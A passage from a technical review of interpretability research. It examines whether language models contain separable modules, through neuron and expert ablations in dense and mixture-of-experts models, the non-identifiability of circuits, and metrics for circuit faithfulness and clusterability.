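Armstrong and colleagues then switched off the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each language and measured the rise in prediction error in nats. A rise of one nat divides the probability the model gives to the right next token by about 2.7 on average. After they subtracted the effect of switching off random neurons, the error rose by 1.82 to 3.37 nats on average for the targeted language and hardly changed for the other languages. In Mistral 7B, switching off the Chinese neurons raised the error by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English.

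Switching off the neurons for one school subject lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 points on that subject and by 3 to 8 points on the others. This effect is weakly selective, though Armstrong and colleagues call the results flat. Their comparison of subjects with languages is also not like for like, because they scored subjects by exam answers and languages by prediction error.

The neuron sets for different languages overlapped by at most 0.003. The sets for different subjects also overlapped very little, by less than 0.02, but deleting those neurons did not separate the subjects cleanly. Low overlap is poor evidence of separation here because the scoring method largely guarantees it. A neuron with an unusually high share for one subject has little left for the others.

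### Kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found a kind of separation that Armstrong and colleagues' method could easily miss. The study tested six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

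Every task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. "The keys on the table" needs "are", for instance, and "The key on the table" needs "is". To estimate a neuron's importance, they multiplied the change in its activation between the two questions by the gradient, which measures how strongly the answer depends on that neuron:

importance = (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient

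A neuron that merely responds to words about tables has the same activation both times, so it scores zero.

Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested them on another. While the model answered a question from the second task, they set each of these neurons to the value it would have had on an altered version of the question. The table shows the average drop in accuracy.

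| Domain the neurons came from | Other tasks in that domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Tasks in the same domain often share vocabulary, which might have produced this pattern. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, an early model that represents the meanings of these words but performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the tasks split only into language and everything else. The finer divisions therefore seem to depend on a model being able to do the reasoning.

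This is the strongest evidence here that dense models have separate machinery for different abilities, but two design choices may exaggerate the separation. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token before the answer, so some of the separation may be between neurons that help write numbers and those that help write words for emotions. They also averaged the damage over all tasks in other domains, which can hide serious harm to a single task. Disabling the social neurons lowered accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9%, so other parts of the model must provide most of that ability or be able to substitute for those neurons.

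The two teams' results are compatible. Exam questions in physics and mathematics can require the same formal reasoning, so both may use parts of the model that social reasoning doesn't. Neither team looked for separate directions, which Saha and colleagues found in recurrent networks whose neurons were mixed.

### What an expert might specialise in

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are small MLPs that replace the single MLP in most blocks. For each token, a router scores the experts and selects a few of them (often 8 out of 128), and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Each block has its own experts and router. Some designs also have shared experts that process every token. The original aim was efficiency, since the model can store far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

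Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, think that experts perform small, precise jobs. By their account, some other researchers think experts specialise in broad subjects such as biology or code, while others think they mostly respond to surface features such as punctuation. As an example of a small job, an expert in an early layer of OLMoE, an open research model, responds to "amine" in "glutamine" and helps the model continue rare chemical terms. This job is related to chemistry but covers only a small part of it.

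Models also differ in how much they divide their experts by language. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 73.4% of the experts in a Nemotron model showed no clear preference between Hebrew and English, compared with 43.8% in a Qwen model. These figures describe which experts the router uses, but researchers have to switch experts off to find out which ones the model depends on.

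### A pre-registered test of Command A+

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters, about 25 billion of which are active for any token. For each token, the model uses eight of its 128 experts plus one shared expert.

The team first ran labelled texts through the model and recorded which experts the router used. They then formed six families of 16 experts each, for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning, by choosing the experts that the router favoured most for that material relative to their overall use. They fixed the families and their supposed functions before switching any experts off, so they could not adjust the hypotheses to fit the results.

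To ablate a family, they stopped the router from choosing its experts in any layer, and other experts took their places. A family counted as a module if it met two conditions:

- The damage to its own material exceeded the damage from switching off 16 random experts (the average of about ten random draws plus two standard deviations).
- The worst damage to any other material was at most a third of the damage to its own.

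Arabic passed easily. On Wikipedia articles, switching off its family of experts raised the prediction error on Arabic by 1.80 nats, well above the limit of 0.64 for random experts. The largest effect on another language was 0.43 nats, on English, which is below the 0.60 allowed (a third of the effect on Arabic). The 1.80-nat rise multiplied Arabic's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, by about six, from 8.2 to 49.

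Salomone and colleagues also applied a stricter rule that allows for sampling error. It compares the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the damage to a family's own material with the high end of the interval for the worst damage elsewhere. For Arabic, the low end was 1.73, which lowered the limit on damage elsewhere to 0.58, and the family still passed. The table gives all six results in nats.

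| Family | Own material | Random limit | Worst elsewhere | One-third limit | Basic rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 | pass by 0.002 | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.12 | pass | fail |
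| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.16 | fail by 0.009 | fail |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | 0.03 | fail | fail |

So one or three of the six families count as modules, depending on the rule. Every family except general reasoning did more damage to its own material than random experts did, but most were not selective.

The "worst elsewhere" column compares languages only with other languages and abilities only with other abilities, so Arabic passed without the table showing whether the model could still do mathematics or write code. Someone who wanted to delete Arabic would need to check that too.

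### How the verdict changes with the measurement

Salomone and colleagues scored the same ablations in several ways. For languages, they compared two collections of text. For abilities, they measured accuracy on tasks, the error in predicting the text of a problem, and the error in predicting its correct solution.

The Spanish family was clearly selective on a standard set of translated passages, but on Wikipedia text the damage to Arabic reached the limit. The Spanish and Arabic families share two experts, which is the average overlap for two random sets of 16 out of 128. Salomone and colleagues did not test whether those two experts caused the damage.

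Whether mathematics counted as a module depended on the measure and the rule. When the measure was how well the model predicted correct solutions, mathematics met the basic rule but not the strict one. When the model had to solve problems, switching off the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and by 11 points on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The 11-point drop is about twice what the one-third rule allows. However, the mathematics test had only 25 problems, so the 16-point drop represents four problems.

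Switching off the family of code experts did not change how many of 60 programming problems the model solved. But it raised the error in predicting the text of programming problems by 1.29 nats and the error on mathematics problems by 0.62, above the limit of 0.43. The code experts therefore help the model process both code and mathematics. A test of 60 problems is too small to show that the model can program without them.

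To check that compression had not made the experts less distinct, the team repeated the ablations on an uncompressed version of the model. Arabic was again the only family to pass the strict rule. Spanish went from just passing the basic rule to just failing it.

The study has a positive control but no negative control. The positive control was Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier researchers had found separate experts for languages and tasks. Salomone and colleagues found the same separation. The sets of experts that the router used most for different languages had an overlap of 0.60 with one another and 0.19 with the sets for tasks, compared with 0.49 and 0.40 in Command A+. This shows that their routing records can reveal a division, but it is a weaker check on the ablation test because the figures measure which experts the router chose.

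A negative control would be a model known to have no modules, or a set of meaningless families put through the same procedure. Without one, we don't know how often the test finds a module where there is none, so the one family out of six that passed may be a false positive.

### Experts that serve every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that routing hardly depends on the subject. They sorted the MMLU questions into nine domains and listed the experts with the largest average routing weight for each. In OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the lists for different domains had an average overlap of about 0.87. Within a layer, two to five experts ranked near the top in almost every domain, and they call this group a standing committee. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight.

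These figures probably overstate how much the subjects share. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, just before the model answers. In a pilot experiment on exam questions with their answer choices, Armstrong and colleagues found that activations at the last token reflected the letter the model was about to choose rather than the subject. An expert that helps produce the letter B would therefore appear on every domain's list. Wang, Xu and colleagues also analysed ordinary web text, but most of their evidence comes from MMLU.

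Switching off the committee in any one of three layers highlighted in the paper reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The model also gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. Guessing would get about 25%, so the ablation seems to have broken the model's ability to answer in the expected form, whether or not it also affected the model's knowledge. The paper acknowledges that it does not systematically compare this with switching off random experts.

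Salomone and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Command A+. Switching off up to 32 of the experts most shared across subjects lowered accuracy on a broad exam by only about 11 points. The models differ greatly in size, and the two teams chose the shared experts differently, so it isn't clear which result is typical.

### Heavy use and real importance

Most of these studies start with the experts that the router uses most. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether usage is a good guide to which experts matter. They used four common statistics, including how often the router chooses an expert and the average weight it gives that expert. At 200 positions in a text, they ranked the active experts by one of the statistics, removed the highest-ranked expert, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then did the same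 with the lowest-ranked expert. If the statistic were a good guide, removing the highest-ranked expert should reliably worsen the prediction more.

They repeated this for each statistic in five layers of three models, and no statistic passed any of the 60 tests. The average difference in damage was always less than 0.23 standard deviations, and its sign varied from layer to layer. Engmann and colleagues then ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them for the particular token, instead of their average weight over the text. This ranking predicted the damage only in the last layer of OLMoE, where the effect was small.

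The likely reason is redundancy. When almost any expert can be removed without much harm, no ranking can predict the harm well. In the tested layers among the first ten of OLMoE's 16, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the error by less than 0.09 nats on average. But in the last layer, removing just two raised it by 0.155 nats.

Engmann and colleagues removed experts at one token at a time, whereas Salomone and colleagues removed whole families of experts everywhere, so the null result doesn't carry over directly. It does weaken any argument that infers an expert's function from routing. It also suggests another explanation for the failures in Command A+, because the experts the router selects most often for code may not be the ones that programming depends on.

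Even for single facts, the rest of a model can't always make up for the parts that are removed. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes a way to choose experts for particular questions. Switching off these experts left GLM-4.5-Air unable to answer 69 of 381 questions (18%) in any language, though switching off random experts also had a noticeable effect.

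### Neurons that cut across experts

An expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and they need not all do the same thing. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron on a set of texts by how much it added to the layer's output:

importance = √(Σ (p·a)²) × ‖w‖

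p is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activation, and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the neuron's output weights. The sum runs over all tokens.

For chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, the 6.25% of neurons with the highest scores in each layer were selected. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Part of the overlap within a domain arises because the router sends similar texts to the same experts, but the overlap inside those experts was also 22 to 40 percentage points higher than expected by chance.

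The neurons for each domain clustered in certain experts. On average, 13% to 23% of the experts held an unusually large share of a given domain's neurons, and together they held 66% to 83% of the neurons selected for that domain alone. The router tended to select these experts more often for that domain. But the same experts also contained neurons for other domains. This would explain why some researchers find experts that are used more for mathematics, while others find that experts don't divide by subject.

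It might also explain some of the failures in Command A+. If an expert contains neurons for both code and mathematics, switching off the whole expert damages both abilities, even if the two sets of neurons are separate. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues report that the models rely on each domain's top neurons, but those neurons are selective only if the other domains still work without them.

The selected neurons also depended on the form of the text. Multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same content shared 35% of their selected neurons on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same form. Someone who uses exam questions to find "medical" neurons will therefore also select neurons related to the question format.

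### Models trained to have specialised experts

Standard training does little to make experts specialise by subject. It usually includes a penalty that encourages the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, but Li, Du and colleagues point out in *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) that a router could achieve this by choosing experts at random. In their text classification experiments, training the router to group examples that change the weights in similar directions produced more specialised experts and raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

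*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trained a language model with 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active per token. Most documents are about one subject, so EMO chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token in that document must use experts from the pool. The pool's size varies at random during training so that the model learns to work with pools of many sizes. Unlike GRAM, which assigns its modules by label, EMO needs only the document boundaries, not information about subjects.

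The researchers compared EMO with a standard model of the same design, trained on the same trillion tokens. For each subject in MMLU and a harder version of it, they kept the experts that the router used most and discarded the rest. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy and the standard model about 10. With an eighth left, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. EMO's experts grouped by subject, while the standard model's grouped by features such as prepositions and punctuation.

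Specialisation slightly lowered some scores. With all its experts in use, EMO scored 57.9% on a group of question-answering tests, compared with 59.7% for the standard model, and 12.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 13.9%. On MMLU it scored slightly higher, at 42.8% compared with 42.4%.

Wang, Bhagia and Min tested whether a subject's experts are enough to handle that subject, but not whether the remaining experts can handle it without them. EMO's results are therefore good evidence that part of a model can be used on its own on a small computer. They don't show that a developer could remove a model's knowledge of biology by deleting its biology experts.

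Developers can also train the experts separately, one for each area, such as mathematics or code, and then combine them. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) presents a method for doing this that lets developers later replace one expert without retraining the others.

### Does script separate better than reasoning?

Salomone and colleagues suggest that abilities separate when they correspond to surface properties of text. Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, so a router can recognise Arabic tokens and send them to particular experts. Mathematics, code and general reasoning, by contrast, all use English words and may require the same steps. Armstrong and colleagues go further and argue that separate neurons form only where the training data already divides by token.

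The results for languages only partly support this. Chinese also has its own script, but its family clearly failed both rules in Command A+. In the dense models, Chinese was among the easiest languages to separate, and Spanish separated well despite sharing an alphabet with English. Script alone can't explain these results. One study selected whole experts and the other selected single neurons, and that difference may matter more, as we would expect from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues' results.

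Han and colleagues' results also count against the stronger claim. Their physical and social questions are both in ordinary English, and the questions in each pair differ by only a few words, yet the models used largely different neurons for the two kinds. Surface features may make separation easier without being necessary for it.

Both suggestions also only explain finished models, since neither team varied the training data. One could train two small models on the same texts, but in one of them encode the words in the biology articles with tokens used nowhere else. The content would be identical, but biology would resemble a foreign language in that model's training data. If biology got its own neurons only in that model, Armstrong and colleagues would be right about the cause.

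The teams agree more closely about code and mathematics. In all three models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, switching off the code neurons lowered accuracy on 150 school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons did. Removing the code experts from Command A+ harmed mathematics more than any other ability besides code. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and code tasks share many of their most important neurons. Deleting a model's ability to program by removing neurons or experts is therefore likely to make it worse at arithmetic too.

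## Is an extracted module the mechanism the network uses?

Most of the studies so far tested a part of a network by running it alone or switching it off. Neither test is enough to establish the third premise of the argument for modules, that the part is the mechanism the network uses. A part can reproduce every output of a network and still be only half of the network's mechanism, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates with a network of two components.

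### Two routes to one answer

The network's input, X, is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X. To find the circuit, an analyst keeps some components, sets the others to 0 and compares the output with the full network's. Keeping only A reproduces every output, because A equals X. So does keeping only B or keeping both.

Picking the smallest circuit that works can't decide between A alone and B alone, because they are the same size. No other impartial rule can either, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Preferring small circuits also rules out the correct account, which is that the network uses both.

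The analyst can find the correct account by changing one component at a time in the full network. An account that leaves out B implies that changing B has no effect. The table compares the network's output after each change with the output each account implies.

| Change | Network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | X | X | X | X |
| A set to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
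| B set to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| B set to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the account with both components matches the network in every row.

A mechanism is identifiable if only one account of it fits the test results. Here, three accounts fit the output comparisons, and more comparisons of the same kind would not rule any of them out. A new kind of test can, and if one of the accounts is exactly right, adding tests can only shorten the list.

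If the network has three copies of X (A, B and C), deleting one component at a time is no longer enough to rule out an account that includes only A and B. Under that account, the network should still give the right answer after any single deletion, because at least one of A and B remains, and it does. Deleting A and B together shows that the account is incomplete, because the network still gives the right answer through C. In a large network, nobody knows in advance how many copies there are or which changes would reveal them.

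### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same problem in trained networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. They then tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 descriptions consistent with its activations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of the network.

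They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two step-by-step recipes for XOR and searching for neurons that carried out the intermediate steps. They tested the candidates with interchange interventions, which copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and check that the output changes as the recipe implies. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 is an example, because A is 1 when X is 1. Both recipes passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different assignments of steps to neurons. So although this kind of test solves the two-component puzzle, it can leave many candidates when the analyst is free to choose which activations represent which step.

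As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four, perhaps because there was less room for duplicates.

These counts may exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has little behaviour to match. The 85 circuits also presumably include some that contain others. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers, but these layers had at most three neurons each.

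### Scores that depend on the ablation

Language models have far too many possible circuits to try them all, so researchers find one and score it. The most studied example handles indirect object identification (IOI). Given "After John and Mary sat down, John passed the salt to", a model should predict "Mary". Researchers traced a circuit for this by hand in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, and reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference:

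score = (circuit's logit for the right name − its logit for the wrong name) / (the same difference in the full model) × 100

If the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 5 and "John" a logit of 2, the difference is 3. A circuit that gives them logits of 4.6 and 2 has a difference of 2.6, so its score is 2.6/3, or about 87%. The literature usually calls such scores faithfulness, but they measure behavioural fidelity.

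In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed how they switched off the rest of the model. The original test had replaced whole components with their average activations. Replacing individual connections instead raised the median faithfulness score well above 100%. Taking the replacement values from a single other prompt lowered the score, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

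The scores also varied between prompts, even with one method. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that scores 200% on one prompt and 0% on another averages 100% without matching the model on either.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, defend circuits against part of this criticism. They found that extreme scores tend to occur where the full model's effect is small, because the score divides by that effect. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01, an error of 1 in the circuit's logit difference changes the score by 10,000 percentage points. This explains the outliers, but not why the median changes with the ablation method.

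The choice of which connections to keep when testing a circuit can matter even more. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search had selected. Much of the accuracy that researchers attribute to a circuit can therefore come from connections outside it.

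Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method helps define the question a circuit is meant to answer. They studied tiny transformers whose workings they knew because a program had written the weights. One of these models calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only information about each character's position. Setting that connection to zero destroys this information, which the model needs. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input. So the connection belongs in a circuit meant to include everything the model needs, but not in one meant to include only what varies between inputs.

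Some apparently conflicting circuits are therefore answers to different questions. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation method to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly. This is encouraging, but the models they tested were far simpler than GPT-2.

### Two circuits for choosing a name

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for a second circuit for the same task. They trained a mask over the roughly 32,500 connections between GPT-2's components, setting everything outside the mask to zero. They then trained another mask with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Both circuits chose the right name on every IOI prompt.

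One of Chen and colleagues' control results casts doubt on their conclusion that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. When they switched off only the first circuit's connections, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between two names, even though the model still had all but 96 of the second circuit's connections. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism in the intact model, it should have kept the model working. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works on its own only because everything that would interfere with it is switched off.

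Other results suggest a shared core. Over 20 runs with the overlap penalty, 11 connections appeared in every circuit, whereas 20 random sets of the same size would almost certainly share none. With these 11 connections alone, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time. With just three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, it did so 86.7% of the time.

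Removing any one of these three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Deleting one part at a time doesn't reveal this dependence, as was also true of the wheel detector and the bias in the toy classifier.

Chen and colleagues reply that even this core is unnecessary, because they found accurate circuits that avoid all three connections. However, they found these circuits only after splitting the prompts by whether the answer is the first or second name mentioned. When the answer is always the first name, a circuit could score perfectly by always choosing that name, so these circuits may not perform the original task.

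The circuits were also more alike when they had to match more of the model's output. With another search method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word. A stricter fidelity test therefore removes some of the alternatives, but two circuits with an overlap of 0.34 still differ in most of their connections.

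### Statements for a regulator

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts using circuits to document this logic would file compatible statements.

Mahale listed seven choices an analyst has to make, including the search method, the ablation method and the fidelity metric, and took every option from published work. Combining the options gave 15,840 ways to search for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced one. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers the circuit mainly used and how widely it was spread. Mahale registered the plan before the main experiment.

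Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour was spread widely over the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it depended on a few components in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses, at least 80%, agree on it. If every analysis used the same fidelity metric, the most influential of the seven choices, 59.4% of pairs would still disagree.

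The 73.2% figure overstates the problem, however. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, so the program described some as narrow and others as widespread. The smallest circuits were also only about 51% accurate, hardly better than guessing, and a careful analyst would not file a statement based on one. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, the statements differed about the layers in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

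A disagreement rate of 27.1% would still be too high for a legal document. But the result comes from one model and one task, and Mahale devised the form of the statement. The Act does not require disclosure of which layers a system uses, and an official would learn little about the system's logic from that information alone.

### Could different circuits carry out one computation?

Makou and colleagues argue that two circuits can look different without being different mechanisms. They had models continue a repeated sequence of words, the task behind the standard example of a transformer circuit. They drew the words from four frequency groups, from rare to common, and a fifth, mixed group as a control. They searched for a circuit three times per group in each of five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

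Circuits for different groups had average overlaps between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model. Repeated searches within one group agreed only slightly better, with overlaps between 0.39 and 0.80, so the differences between groups are weak evidence that models copy rare and common words differently. Connections selected for only one group improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues could also swap internal activations between runs on rare and common words, which is harder to explain if the computations differ.

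To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the same tests found the difference in those six.

This is strong evidence that low overlap between circuits does not establish separate mechanisms, though the argument applies less directly to Chen and colleagues' pairs, whose overlaps were far lower. Mahale tested the argument on the circuits in the regulatory study by using Cohen's kappa to measure whether they were right about the same prompts. Kappa is 0 if two circuits agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.015 overall and stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate, so those circuits were not interchangeable.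 Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits perform the same computation.

### Certifying that a circuit is stable

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a circuit as a product of both the model and the procedure used to find it, and notes that researchers rarely report how uncertain their circuits are. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against one source of uncertainty, the choice of examples.

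To find the circuit for a class such as crocodiles, they take a set of crocodile photographs and delete each one with probability p. They run an ordinary circuit search on the rest and repeat this 1,000 times with different deletions. A neuron enters the certified circuit only if the search selects it with a probability above a threshold τ. With 99.9% confidence, that decision would then stay the same after any r changes to the original set of photographs, where a change adds, removes or replaces one photograph and

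r = ln(1.5 − τ)/ln(p), rounded down

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues normally use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. With these values, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. To cover five changes at the same threshold, each run would have to delete about 89% of the photographs, leaving few to search with unless the set is large.

The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and scored higher. On ImageNet, they classified 95% of photographs correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full ResNet-101. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network scored 7%.

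A circuit that is right on 94% of the photographs cannot be reproducing a network that is right on 7% of them, because the two must disagree on at least 87%. Anani and colleagues take the circuit's high score as a sign that certification keeps the features that matter and drops misleading ones. A simpler explanation is that they tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. Pan and Rajan's digit modules identified every input as their own digit until the repair stage taught them to reject other digits.

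A stable circuit is therefore not necessarily faithful. In the two-component network, a search that always returned A would be stable but would always miss B. The guarantee also applies only when the analyst's other choices are fixed. In Mahale's experiment, varying the sample of prompts accounted for almost none of the disagreement, and standardising the sample reduced the disagreement rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Certification is a useful check against overfitting to a few examples, but in that experiment it would have addressed the least important source of disagreement.

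### Narrowing the candidates with more tests

Testing more combinations of changes is a more promising reply. Deleting the three IOI connections in pairs revealed an effect that deleting them one at a time missed. But GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of connections and far more groups of three or four, so nobody can test them all. Researchers have to sample combinations or search for the most damaging ones, as VPD does with its adversarial ablations.

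Analysts can also compare their results with those from an untrained network, as Pochinkov and colleagues did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions. In the paper's version of this test, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations better than chance at every layer, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomised copies of BERT.

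This control takes little enough compute to run routinely. With 20 random copies, a result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05. Passing shows that an explanation depends on what the network learned, but several incompatible explanations could all pass.

If several explanations pass every test, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the two-component network, an analyst who had only compared outputs would report that A alone, B alone or both together could explain the behaviour. This is less satisfying than a diagram of one circuit, but readers can see which question remains open.

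### When the true mechanism matters

Some researchers take a pragmatic view, in which an explanation only has to help people predict and control a system. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results. Having both does no harm, but competing circuits are a problem when they give different predictions for inputs the system will receive.

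Suppose a spam filter works like the two-component network, with A checking the sender and B checking the text. In the test set, every spam message has both a suspicious sender and suspicious text, and ordinary messages have neither, so A alone reproduces all the filter's answers. An auditor who took A for the whole mechanism would expect the filter to deliver a friend's message that quotes a scam as a warning, but the filter blocks it because B flags the quoted text. An auditor who wants to predict behaviour on new inputs therefore needs a mechanistically faithful account, at least of the parts those inputs could affect. Measuring boundary disagreement, as Lee and colleagues do, can expose some wrong accounts, but it would not expose this one unless the test included a message on which A and B differ.

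New wording can cause the same problem in language models. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence pattern, with almost no overlap between the groups. As Makou and colleagues showed, low overlap alone doesn't prove that the computations differ. But an auditor who has studied only one sentence pattern has no good reason to assume that the same circuit handles the next one. Wu and colleagues think it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

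A developer can sometimes delete an ability without knowing which routes the model used to produce it, as long as the deletion disables all of them. If the developer deleted only A from the spam filter, the filter would still block all the spam in the test set, so the first test would reveal the mistake. Deleting A, B and several unrelated components would stop the filter from blocking spam, even if the developer completely misunderstood how it worked. The developer can then test the altered model directly for the unwanted ability and for everything it should still do.

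Those tests have to go beyond the prompts that guided the deletion. They should include new phrasings, deliberate attempts to bring the ability back, and retraining, which Shilov and colleagues used to measure how quickly a model relearned biology. A backup route that none of these tests activates would still go undetected, and finding it would require knowing more about the model's mechanism.

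## Are modular networks easier to inspect?

Modules could help an auditor by leaving less to read, by letting the auditor check one part without the others, or by helping the auditor predict what the network will do. One benefit doesn't guarantee the others. A circuit with ten connections is quick to read, but it can still mislead an auditor about how the network handles new inputs. Experiments on modular training have mostly measured how much there is to read.

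### Connections within and between clusters

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* proposed an early measure of how easily a network splits up. It divides the neurons into clusters and calculates the normalised cut, or n-cut, by adding up this fraction for every cluster:

(strength of the connections leaving the cluster) / (total strength of the connections at each of its neurons)

A connection's strength is the absolute value of its weight. A connection inside a cluster counts twice in the denominator because it joins two of the cluster's neurons.

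Suppose we divide the toy classifier into a cat cluster (fur, whiskers and the cat output), a dog cluster (snout and the dog output) and a truck cluster (wheels and the truck output). Only the connection from fur to "dog", with strength 2, crosses between clusters. The fractions are 2/10 for cats, 2/6 for dogs and 0 for trucks, so the n-cut is 0.53. Complete separation would give 0, and the maximum for three clusters is 3. Despite the low score, the dog cluster can't work alone, because recognising dogs also requires the fur detector.

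Any network with a few large weights and many small ones divides fairly easily, so the 2021 study also compared each network with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer. Six large ImageNet classifiers were reliably easier to divide than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Versions of VGG trained on CIFAR-10 were usually no easier to divide than their shuffled copies, except for some trained with dropout and then pruned.

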